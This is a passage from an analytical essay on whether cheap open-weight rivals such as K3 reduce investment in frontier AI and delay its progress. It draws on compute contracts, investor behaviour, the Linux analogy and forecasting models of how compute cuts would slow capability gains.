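Anthropic's cash in June and the proceeds of the listing add up to about $249 billion, less than a third of the $800 billion in payments. Customers will have to supply most of the rest. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would be $80 billion a year, twice the rate at which Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter and more than its annualised revenue.

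The commitments were still growing after K3. According to Parekh's earlier summary, a draft of the S-1 that leaked in October put the commitment to Microsoft at $31 billion, which is $14 billion less than the published figure. The draft also described deals worth up to another $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating. Anthropic owes much of this money however little compute it uses. A laboratory with such contracts can't cut its spending quickly, so a fall in its expected profits might take years to appear in its accounts.

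Some of the investment comes from companies that expect to get it back as sales. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the other four buyers in Anthropic's private sale supplied 22% of the money raised in November. They received shares without votes, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as held mainly by "strategic business partners". OpenAI agreed to buy Nvidia's chips under a similar arrangement, according to an interview with Rolfes in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. The money does buy compute, but a supplier can accept a poor return on its shares if it earns enough from selling chips. Rolfes adds that Nvidia can also offer strong open models of its own at low cost, which could put pressure on Anthropic's prices.

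The whole build-out therefore depends on a small group of companies that invest in and trade with one another. Google owns shares in Anthropic, resells its models and competes with it through Gemini. Google's chips and cloud service account for about $276 billion of Anthropic's commitments, roughly a third of the total. SpaceX sells computing power to Anthropic while developing Grok. Two customers, reportedly Amazon and Google, supplied almost a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to 陈. Iuri Struta of S&P Global found that private investors had become very reluctant to fund ordinary software and financial technology companies after putting so much of their money into AI.

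## Why investors may keep paying, and what that proves

The record sums that investors put into AI in 2025 and 2026 do not by themselves refute Ball, whose claim is about how much companies would have spent without cheap rivals. A commentary on Tufts University's website concludes that DeepSeek brought "no changes in investment trends", since demand for American chips and data centres did not slow. But that evidence shows only how much companies did spend.

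### Spending with and without cheap rivals

Suppose spending on frontier models doubles in a year, from $100 billion to $200 billion. The effect of cheap rivals on that spending depends on what it would have been without them, which nobody can observe.

| Spending without cheap rivals | Effect of the rivals |
|---|---|
| $150 billion | $50 billion more |
| $200 billion | None |
| $300 billion | $100 billion less |

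An observer would see the same doubling in every row. The shortfall can also grow over time. If spending starts at $100 billion and doubles each year for three years, when it would otherwise have tripled each year, it reaches $800 billion instead of $2.7 trillion.

Rising investment rules out the most extreme version of the claim, that cheap models stop frontier investment soon after they appear. It also makes a very large effect hard to believe. If cheap rivals had reduced the large technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026 by 90%, to about $700 billion, those companies would otherwise have spent about $7 trillion, more than a fifth of what the American economy produces in a year. A reduction of a third is harder to dismiss, because it implies that they would otherwise have spent about $1.05 trillion.

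A shortage of chips could hide the effect of cheap rivals for a while. Thompson argued in July that a lack of compute was limiting the supply of frontier AI. Suppose chip makers can produce 10 million chips a year, and AI companies would want 15 million if they had no cheap rivals but only 12 million if they did. They would get 10 million either way. Weaker demand would lower the price of chips, but AI companies would get just as many until chip makers expanded production. Chip makers might also build fewer factories, which would leave AI companies with fewer chips years later.

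Share prices react fast enough to show the effect of a single release, but they reflect expected profits rather than planned spending. Nvidia's shares plunged after R1's release, for example, but its biggest customers still raised their budgets.

### Reasons to keep investing

A laboratory can lose market share and margin on every model and still earn more in total if the market grows fast enough. Thompson expects spending on serving customers to grow much faster than training costs, so that laboratories can make up for lower prices with volume. The growth would have to be large. If a laboratory's gross profit per task falls from 50 cents to 20 cents, it needs two and a half times as many tasks to earn the same total. If the next training run also costs three times as much as the last, it needs seven and a half times as many for gross profit to keep pace. Investors relying on growth would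 be wrong if use kept rising while the laboratories' total gross profit fell. OpenRouter has seen spending lag behind token use since October, which shows slower revenue growth but not yet a fall in profit.

Thompson thinks scarcity is also holding prices up. In his example, three suppliers can each make ten units of a commodity, at $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Buyers want 25 units, so the price settles at $20, the cost of the most expensive supplier they need. The cheapest supplier earns $10 a unit and the most expensive earns nothing. Thompson believes OpenAI and Anthropic are probably among the cheapest producers of frontier-quality answers, because they serve models at large scale and use their best models to reduce costs. But if the two cheaper suppliers expanded until nobody needed the third, the price would fall towards $15 and the cheapest supplier's profit per unit would halve. A glut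 of compute could therefore hurt the laboratories even if followers did not improve.

Chip makers and cloud companies can make money whichever model customers choose. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* points out that only a few laboratories sell the model itself, while everyone else buys models or uses them to make other products more valuable. The first signatories of the July letter defending open weights (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026) fit that description. They included Dell, IBM and Microsoft, which sell hardware or computing, and software companies such as Box and ServiceNow. Michele Catasta of Replit, a coding company that also signed, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone in the industry would welcome.

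These companies are assuming that cheaper models will lead customers to use more computing in total. Falling chip rents, half-empty data centres or a large shift to models that customers run on their own machines would be evidence against this. If the assumption holds, capital expenditure could keep rising while frontier training shrinks, because a data centre counts as capital expenditure whether it serves K3 or trains a better model. Ball would then be wrong about total capital expenditure but could still be right about progress at the frontier.

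Other investors are hoping for a very large return. The University of Michigan's $20 million investment in OpenAI is now worth $2 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026). An investor who expects a hundredfold return from success can tolerate a high risk of failure. If the chance of success is 3%, each dollar invested is worth $3 on average. If cheap rivals halve that chance, it is still worth $1.50, so the investor still buys. But the shares are worth half as much, so a company that sells a fixed number of them raises half as much money. Investors can therefore keep buying even when companies lose much of their funding.

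Anthropic was already worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Buyers cannot have been attracted by the prospect of a hundredfold return, because that would make the company worth more than the whole world produces in a year. They need Anthropic to earn very large profits for a long time. *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) says investors expected such profits because they thought the market for highly capable AI would be vast and the cost of reaching the frontier would keep small competitors out. K3 weakened the second reason, since Moonshot had raised far less money than the companies it nearly matched.

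Some investors are betting on a lasting lead instead. *Kimi*, an essay from the venture firm Wing, raises the possibility that a lead of a few months could become permanent if laboratories use their unreleased models to build better ones. In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) agrees that any single model becomes a cheap commodity, but argues that a laboratory can profit by staying ahead from one model to the next. Both arguments would look weak if followers still matched new models within a few months after AI was doing much of the leaders' research.

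Companies also do some of this spending to serve existing customers. Thompson expects that to become the larger use of compute, and a company will buy chips for paying customers even if it doubts that the next model will earn back its cost. But at Anthropic, serving customers was still the smaller part of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, so it cannot explain most of that company's spending. The split between serving and training capacity can also change, because a laboratory that loses customers can use many of the same chips for research.

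Finally, companies may be spending because they have already promised to. Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in eleven months, according to the headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Long contracts can explain why spending continues after a shock, but not why a company signs new ones, and Anthropic's commitments were still growing after K3. Anthropic can also cancel its SpaceX contract early and wanted a similar option from Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). The SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic keeps paying for a contract it could cancel, that is better evidence of its confidence than payments it cannot avoid.

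### Investors who hold back

An investor's decision to buy or pass on AI shares doesn't show whether Ball is right. Brad Briner, North Carolina's treasurer, avoided a direct stake in SpaceX because its proposed valuation of at least $1.75 trillion left little room for growth, according to AllMind's *North Carolina Treasurer passes on SpaceX citing valuation concerns; favors OpenAI, Anthropic*. But he objected only to SpaceX's price, and his state had invested about $40 million in OpenAI and committed roughly $250 million to Anthropic, the two companies that cheap models threaten most directly.

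A university that already owns a lot of AI shares may also want to spread its risk. Webull reports that Washington University in St. Louis has $17 billion in assets, over a tenth of them in SpaceX. If the university sold some of those shares or refused to buy more, it might be trying to avoid depending on one company, whatever it thought of cheap models. It also stands to gain if xAI succeeds, because SpaceX owns xAI.

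Investors' stated reasons are more useful evidence than their purchases. The asset manager Wellington says K3 made investors worry about American AI providers. That worry supports the idea that cheap rivals lower expected profits, but many of those investors may have kept their shares anyway.

### Stout's argument and the example of Linux

Stout argues that investment doesn't depend on frontier models staying scarce. If an open model can catch up within a few quarters, Stout says, parts of the model business are becoming a commodity, as happens in many industries. The free operating system Linux does much of what Windows and macOS do, yet investment in computing continued. Companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on Linux, and profits moved to data, distribution, applications and systems integration. Demand for such products, which economists call complements, rises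 when the product they go with gets cheaper, so a company that sells a complement may want the other product to be free.

Stout then argues that if customers keep paying for frontier models, free models are little threat to the companies that build them. If customers switch, they have decided that the extra capability isn't worth the extra price, and Stout thinks investors should accept that decision. Stout concludes that Ball cannot plausibly hold both that frontier capability is very valuable and that open weights will eliminate investment in it.

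This is right about a customer who switches while the frontier model is still clearly better, but a customer may also wait until a free model has caught up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers would pay $1 billion a month, above serving costs, for a new model's advantage over the free one. The training run costs $5 billion, and an equally good free model appears after four months. The laboratory can earn at most $4 billion, so it doesn't build the model. Yet over two years the same capability would have been worth $24 billion to customers, far more than it cost. They would switch in the fifth month because they could then get it free. Ball can therefore hold both beliefs if leads are short enough.

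So far, customers are mostly paying for the better models. Axios reported that companies were moving towards cheaper Chinese models even before K3, but Wing found that open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's marketplace and received under 4% of the spending. On OpenRouter, they received just over a quarter of the spending by November. Stout's first possibility describes the 2026 market better than the second, though less well than it described the market a year earlier.

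One weakness of the comparison with Linux is that a training run costs far more than a typical contribution to Linux. Many companies improved Linux a little at a time, each adding what it needed. A company that would gain $300 million from a $1 million piece of software has good reason to write it, even if competitors can use it too. Suppose instead that twenty companies would each gain $300 million from a $3 billion training run. Together they would gain $6 billion, but none would pay for the run alone. They could contribute $150 million each, but each would be better off if the others paid and it downloaded the weights for free.

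Large sellers of complements can solve this problem alone. A cloud company that expected a free frontier model to bring in $5 billion of extra profit would pay $3 billion to train it, whoever else benefited. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel argues that open-weight models make large research budgets harder to justify, but also expects technology giants to keep funding AI from their other businesses even when AI earns little. Chinese companies may be doing the same. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving the weights away and selling the products around them.

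Nicolas also cites email and the web as free technologies that support enormous businesses. But they were cheap to design, and most of the profits went to companies that had not invented them. If profits moved entirely from models to other products, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in a similar position to those inventors unless they sold those products themselves. They have started to do so with their coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. Thompson says users tend to stay with whichever of the two they tried first.

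If Stout is right, total investment could hold up even as its source shifted from companies that sell models to companies that sell complements. Frontier training would then receive as much money as before only if better models increased the complement sellers' profits enough. We can't infer from Linux whether they would, because no Linux developer ever had to raise billions of dollars to build the next version.

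Stout thinks opponents of Chinese open models have a better argument in trade law. A foreign company that sells below cost and harms a domestic industry may be guilty of dumping, but the complaint needs evidence of both. Stout also doubts that a company giving its model away could later raise prices enough to recover its losses, which is usually the purpose of selling below cost. If Sharma is right about the Chinese strategy, though, the company could recover its losses by selling other products instead.

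### Would the state end up paying?

Ball expects AI to become a public good that the state pays for. In the post that onusoz copied, Ball recalls that many self-described accelerationists lobbied the government for "an eleven or twelve-figure federally funded data center", where start-ups could train models at subsidized rates and then give them away. They told Ball that AI could not progress any other way.

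Eleven-figure sums start at $10 billion and twelve-figure sums at $100 billion, or about 1.4% and 14% of what the large technology companies are spending on capital projects in 2026. Even the twelve-figure project would leave most of the industry's data centres in private hands.

The lobbying gives some support to Ball's prediction, because it suggests that people who favoured free models doubted private investors would fund them. But Ball is the only source for these conversations and doesn't name anyone. The open-weights letter asked policymakers for milder measures: wider access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and investment in shared training data, tools and tests. These would subsidise some training without making the state the main provider of AI.

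Stout replies that a public good doesn't need a public owner. To economists, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop people from using. Open-weight models come close to this definition, and so does open-source software, which private companies and volunteers supply. Stout is right that the state doesn't automatically have to provide a public good, but state provision becomes more likely if a training run costs more than any company that sells complementary products is willing to pay.

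State funding would also complicate Ball's argument. If the government replaced all the money that private investors withdrew, open-weight models would discourage private investment without slowing progress. Ball's argument holds only if the state would spend less money than investors would have, or spend it less well. The government might also take control for reasons unrelated to cheap models. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for nationalising the leading laboratories partly because he expects them to make too much money, which is the opposite of what Ball predicts.

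### Developers behind the leaders

If cheap models discourage investors, the effect should appear first among developers whose models are no better than the best free ones. Unlike a leader, these companies have no advantage to charge for.

Meta is the most prominent example of a company that changed course. It began releasing its open-weight Llama models in 2023. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* quotes a letter from the next year in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to invest in research as it would for a closed developer. Meta could give models away because it earns its money from advertising, but Zuckerberg's comparison supports Ball's view of companies that sell them.

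Meta then became less open. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of more advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, was closed and at first used mostly in Meta's own products, though the company hoped to open later versions (Fortune, 2026). Commentators suspected a financial motive. A columnist at TechCentral expected Meta to seek a return on its growing spending, and Jewish World Review reports that the company had begun to favour models it could keep private and charge for.

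The change did not last. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). Zuckerberg said open models would help prevent a harmful concentration of power (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). Nolan suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. K3 had come out less than a month earlier, but it cannot have been the original reason, because Meta's plan to resume open releases had been known since April (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

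Cheap models do not seem to have discouraged Meta from investing. It stopped giving away its best models for a while, but it kept training them. Its capital expenditure could reach $145 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*, about twice what it planned for 2025. Meta could have put a free Chinese model in its apps instead of training its own, although that would have carried political risks.

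Meta's planned lease of chips to Anthropic may be a sign of discouragement, since Meta can't train its own models on chips it rents out. But the deal would be worth $10 billion over two years, or about 3% of Meta's capital expenditure per year. SemiAnalysis expects Meta to rent out far more if its AI laboratory fails. Even then, Meta might have lost its reason to train models because the leading models are too good, rather than because of cheap followers. Thompson says customers want Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in particular and have much less interest in weaker ones.

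Several smaller companies did give up training large models, for mixed reasons. In August 2024 Character.AI, which makes AI companions, said it would rely more on other companies' models because many more had become available. That is the effect Ball describes, but Google had just hired Character.AI's founders, which gave the company another reason to change its plans. A month later Jonas Andrulis, head of the German company Aleph Alpha, said that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. In early 2025 the Chinese start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, argued that only the biggest technology companies could afford to continue, and 01.AI later built products on DeepSeek's models.

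Lee puts much of the blame on the cost of keeping up with rich competitors, which would exist even without free models. Free models did make it easier to leave, because a company could stop training its own models and build on a free one. When such a company stops, progress at the frontier may not slow immediately, since the company was only repeating what others had done. Progress could slow later if one of the companies that gave up would have become a leader.

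New developers have kept arriving. Thinking Machines released its first model in July 2026, although Nathan Lambert did not consider it comparable to K3. In Interconnects that month, Lambert ranked five developers below Moonshot: SpaceX, Zhipu, Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. All except Zhipu belong to groups with large businesses outside AI models. We would expect this if free models discouraged independent companies while companies selling complementary products kept investing. But rich companies are also the ones that can afford to train large models, so we can't tell from the ranking how many independent developers would have kept competing if there were no free models.

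## From spending to the speed of progress

If cheap rivals reduce investment, the effect on progress depends on how much progress the lost money would have funded. Most of it would have gone to compute, which laboratories use for training runs and for experiments on how to improve the next model. A smaller budget therefore means smaller training runs immediately and slower improvement in methods later.

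### What extra compute buys

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine both effects in one model. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The model has two equations:

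time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

C is the compute used in the training run, E is the compute spent on experiments, and k, λ and β are constants. A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a training run achieves what would have taken twice the compute with the old methods.

The diminishing returns come from the function F. The researchers estimate that, with the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon only about 2.8 times as long. A laboratory therefore has to keep multiplying its compute to improve at a steady pace.

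In the second equation, experiments improve the algorithms, but ideas become harder to find as the algorithms get better. Steady progress therefore needs more experiments every year. If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too. The researchers expect this adjustment to take months rather than years. They conclude from the two equations that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

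Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single rate explained about 91% of the variation within them. The largest models gained slightly less than that rate predicts. The researchers call the results consistent with their theory but not decisive, because the test covered only two families.

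The second equation is easier to dispute, because it makes experimental compute the only limit on research. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) names researchers' time as the other main input. It predicts that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", because companies would compensate by investing more in algorithms.

That is a reasonable forecast for a shortage of chips, but Ball predicts a shortage of money. A laboratory that cannot raise enough for chips will also struggle to pay for more researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add staff to their model, they estimate that halving the growth of compute would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% if hiring continued as before, and by 50% if hiring slowed as well.

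### Two years of slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that compute for training frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold a year, it doubles every five and a half months and grows twentyfold in two years. If growth slowed to a doubling every eleven months, compute would take two years to grow 4.5-fold instead of one. If growth returned to the old rate after those two years, the leaders' compute would stay a year behind where it would have been.

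The length of a capability's delay depends on how quickly algorithms improve in the meantime. The table covers a capability that would otherwise have arrived two years after the slowdown began.

| Algorithms during the slowdown | Progress made in two years, at the old pace | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down as much as compute does | 12 months' worth | 12 months |
| Slow down less, because hiring continues | 13 months' worth | 11 months |
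| Still improve 2 times a year | 16 months' worth | 8 months |
| Still improve 3.5 times a year | 17.5 months' worth | 6.5 months |
| Still improve 37 times a year | 20.5 months' worth | 3.5 months |

The last three rows assume that a lack of compute doesn't slow research at all. Their rates are the middle and the two ends of the range Whitfill and colleagues estimate for algorithmic progress, and the gap between them shows how poorly anyone can measure it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and also found rates somewhat above earlier estimates.

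The delay could therefore range from about three to twelve months, but longer delays are more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so such a large cut would almost certainly force them to run fewer experiments. They would presumably drop the least promising ones first, and algorithmic progress would take some months to slow down, so the delay might be a little less than a year.

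This scenario is extreme, though. If chips double in power every two years at the same price, the leaders' spending on compute would still more than double over the two years. Without the slowdown, it would have grown tenfold, so by the end they would be spending less than a quarter of what they otherwise would.

A milder case is a permanent one-third cut in investment, which the record of 2025 and 2026 does not rule out. Compute that grows 4.5 times a year makes up a one-third loss in a little over three months. If experiments also fall by a third, each new capability arrives about three months late. If algorithms keep improving at 3.5 times a year despite the cut, the delay is less than two months.

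Delays keep growing if spending growth never recovers. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to spending forecasts that OpenAI made in 2025, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. Agents that succeed at month-long tasks half the time then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. Agents that succeed 80% of the time arrive seven years later than on that trend. The forecasts predate the record funding of 2026, and the paper doesn't attribute the slowdown to cheap rivals. The results do show that, over a decade, rivals would delay progress much more by reducing the growth of spending every year than by reducing its level once.

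All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a single number. *GATE*, Epoch AI's simulation of AI and the economy, does the same. Its documentation warns that an improvement may help more at some scales of compute than at others, and that the simulation leaves out the quantity and quality of training data. If a shortage of data is already holding the leaders back, extra money for chips buys less progress, and losing that money slows progress less.

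### The pace of the frontier since 2024

Progress at the frontier has not slowed so far. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about fifteen a year afterwards. METR's time horizon also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. According to figures from Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first one came out in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning have improved by only six. A change of method therefore seems to have sped up progress considerably. This is a problem for Whitfill and colleagues' model, which assumes that the time horizon and compute both grow at constant rates.

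The record score rose from about 137 points in September 2024 to 162 in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5. A straight line through the record scores from that period would reach about 168 by 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. That model scored 174, about five months ahead of the line. The 11.5-point gain between the two Fable models took five months, about twice the usual pace.

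R1's effects have had time to show in these figures, but K3's have not. After raising money, a laboratory usually needs a year or more to order chips, wait for a data centre, run experiments and train the model. The models of 2026 therefore depend heavily on decisions companies made in 2025, after R1 had frightened investors. Between OpenAI's o1, released a month before R1, and Fable 5, the frontier still rose by more than 13 points a year, so R1 did not cause a lasting drop in the speed of progress. Fable 5.2 provides almost no evidence about K3's effect, because it came out less than four months after K3. If K3 has discouraged investment, the effect should begin to appear in the models of late 2027.

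The figures also don't show how fast the frontier would have moved without cheap rivals. Gains from reasoning models and from AI's growing help with research could have hidden a slowdown caused by weaker investment. A small slowdown would also be hard to detect with the index. A three-month delay corresponds to about 3.5 points, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5's score extends about three points either side. A twelve-month delay would correspond to 14 points and be much easier to see, but an observer would still need to know what caused it.

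According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the record has passed from one laboratory to another twelve times since March 2023. The companies setting these records were mostly trying to beat each other, so their rivalry contributed at least as much to the rise in the index as the companies that followed with cheap models did.

### What leaders can learn from followers

Followers could also speed up progress at the frontier by publishing methods that leaders then use. The best-documented case is Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot built on academic work. In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. Academic researchers looked for ways to replace these comparisons with a fixed-size memory, so that doubling the length of the text only doubles the work.

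One result was Gated Delta Networks, which drew on an earlier design called Mamba, as Lambert notes in Interconnects. For each token, the method works roughly as follows:

1. The model looks up what its memory already holds under that token's label.
2. It writes in only the difference between the old information and the new.
3. It lets older contents fade, so that the memory doesn't fill up.

Moonshot's version lets different parts of the memory fade at different speeds. The academic idea took about a year and a half to reach K3.

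Academics developed much of the idea, but few universities could have paid to test it in a model as large as K3. Moonshot paid for that test, and anyone can now see that the idea works at that scale. A leading company considering something similar can skip some of its own experiments. However, the companies known to use related designs, such as Alibaba and Nvidia, were not at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether they have adopted the idea, rejected it or found it first.

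DeepSeek has published several methods that other developers can use:

- *Multi-head latent attention* compresses what a model has to remember about earlier tokens. Serving long texts then takes less memory, so one chip can handle more users.
- *Load balancing without an extra penalty* helps models that contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. K3, for example, uses 16 out of 896. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts each expert's chance of selection, raising it when the expert is underused and lowering it when the expert is overloaded.
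- *Group relative policy optimisation* makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The model writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm rewards those that score above the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the average score is 0.25, so the right answer gets a positive signal and the others a negative one. Older methods trained a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be.

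Mowshowitz quotes a breakdown of K3's ingredients by the researcher Gavin Leech, which includes descendants of the first two methods. Leech, an outsider, guessed that Western frontier models had already absorbed most such ideas. If so, leaders do learn from followers, but they learned little from K3 itself. Leech also guessed that only about a tenth of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from innovations that Western models lacked.

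Leaders could gain a lot from borrowed ideas compared with what they would lose from lower investment. A borrowed idea that made the remaining compute 1.5 times as effective would fully offset a permanent one-third cut in compute. The 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot reported for K3 would be more than enough if leaders could copy all of it and had none of it already. If they already had equivalents for most of it and gained only 20% in efficiency, their models would arrive less than a month sooner.

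Only published research has this effect. A cheap closed model puts the same pressure on a leader's prices, but the leader learns much less from it. Open weights also reveal less than a full account of how a developer built a model. Someone who downloads a model can study its design and adapt it, but can't repeat the training without the data and code. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) writes that machine learning advanced quickly because researchers shared their tasks, benchmarks and code, and competed openly on the same problems. Recht gives protein structure prediction as one success of this approach.

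Mowshowitz believes that open releases have helped others build better models in the past. He also says that R1 forced other laboratories to release some of their models and features earlier. An earlier release gives customers access sooner, but doesn't necessarily mean that researchers discovered anything sooner.

### Whether wider use helps the frontier

Low prices could also help leaders by getting more people to use AI. A business that builds an agent on a cheap model may later pay for a better one when the agent fails at something valuable. The business also learns which jobs AI can do, and the added demand for computing gives cloud companies a reason to build more data centres. *GATE* includes a broader version of this loop, in which AI does more of the economy's work, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. But the simulation has a planner making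 those investments for society as a whole, while real laboratories will invest only if enough of the extra output reaches them as revenue.

Tunguz describes a cycle in which closed models pull ahead, open models catch up, and "the whole market moves faster". His chart of user ratings fits the first two parts. Closed models led by a wide margin in 2023, the two sides were close for most of a year after R1, and then GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 moved ahead. The chart can't show that the cycle made the market move faster.

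In Interconnects, Lambert suggests that nearly every business could eventually adapt an open model into an agent for its own field, but says that this will take an extremely long time. Leaders would have to survive on thinner margins until that demand arrived. He adds that the ability to adapt an open model could become irrelevant if closed models get too far ahead.

### Progress for whom?

Neil Chilson disagreed with Ball, arguing that solving problems in the world is acceleration too. Chizhik calls Chilson a former chief economist of the Federal Trade Commission, apparently by mistake. *About Neil* (2025), a biography prepared for a congressional hearing, describes him as a lawyer and computer scientist who had been the commission's chief technologist, and a Senate Rules Committee biography gives his title as "acting Chief Technologist". He was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute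 at the time of the hearing.

Ball accepted that open models help in the short term but, in Chizhik's account, continued to argue that they discourage long-term investment. His position is compatible with Chilson's, since Chilson is talking about diffusion and Ball about the frontier. Krish Ray, a developer, suggested that distributing capable AI widely might be the most effective way to accelerate progress, which conflicts more directly with Ball's view. If "progress" includes the frontier, wider use would have to produce enough revenue, ideas or research to outweigh the lost investment.

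The choice between faster diffusion and a faster frontier depends on how much more valuable future models will be. In a hypothetical example, 100 million people each get $1,000 a year of benefit from today's AI, and a better model would raise that to $1,500. Delaying the better model by six months costs them $25 billion. If cheap models bring in another 100 million people during those six months, the newcomers gain $50 billion, so diffusion is worth more. If the better model would instead raise the benefit to $5,000, the delay costs $200 billion and the faster frontier is worth more. People who expect the next models to transform medicine or science will put more weight on Ball's concern, and people who see great unused value in existing models will put more on Chilson's.

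### Whether a slowdown would be welcome

Ball thinks accelerationists who welcome open models are undermining their own goal, but doesn't argue in the post that slower progress would be bad. Someone who wants slower progress could accept the whole argument and conclude that there should be more open models.

In Interconnects, Lambert calls slower progress at the frontier with wider diffusion "a net good for society". He thinks it would give people more time to deal with the problems that new capabilities bring, and would leave less power with a few laboratories, any of which might fail to control the technology safely. But he also wants American companies to keep making the best models, and thinks it safest for people to first use those models under controlled access, several months before similar open-weight models appear. He therefore wants the leading companies to earn less, but still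 enough to stay ahead.

Many people inside the laboratories share the concern about speed. According to Latent Space, over 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories signed a statement in July 2026 warning that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Signing it did not mean endorsing cheap rivals as the remedy. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that governments should stop frontier development altogether, but that this doesn't require banning open weights because current open models are too weak to improve themselves. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

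Someone who wants slower frontier progress may still object to using open models to achieve it, because these models also give more people dangerous capabilities and nobody can withdraw them after release. Before K3's weights came out, Mowshowitz estimated about a 10% chance that people would regret the release and about a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake. He expected the risk to be greater with stronger models.

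A three-month delay would do fairly little harm to people waiting for better models, but it would also give safety researchers and governments little extra time. A year would matter more to everyone, though a laboratory that slowed down for lack of money would not necessarily spend the time on safety. It might also cut safety work, since few customers pay for it directly.
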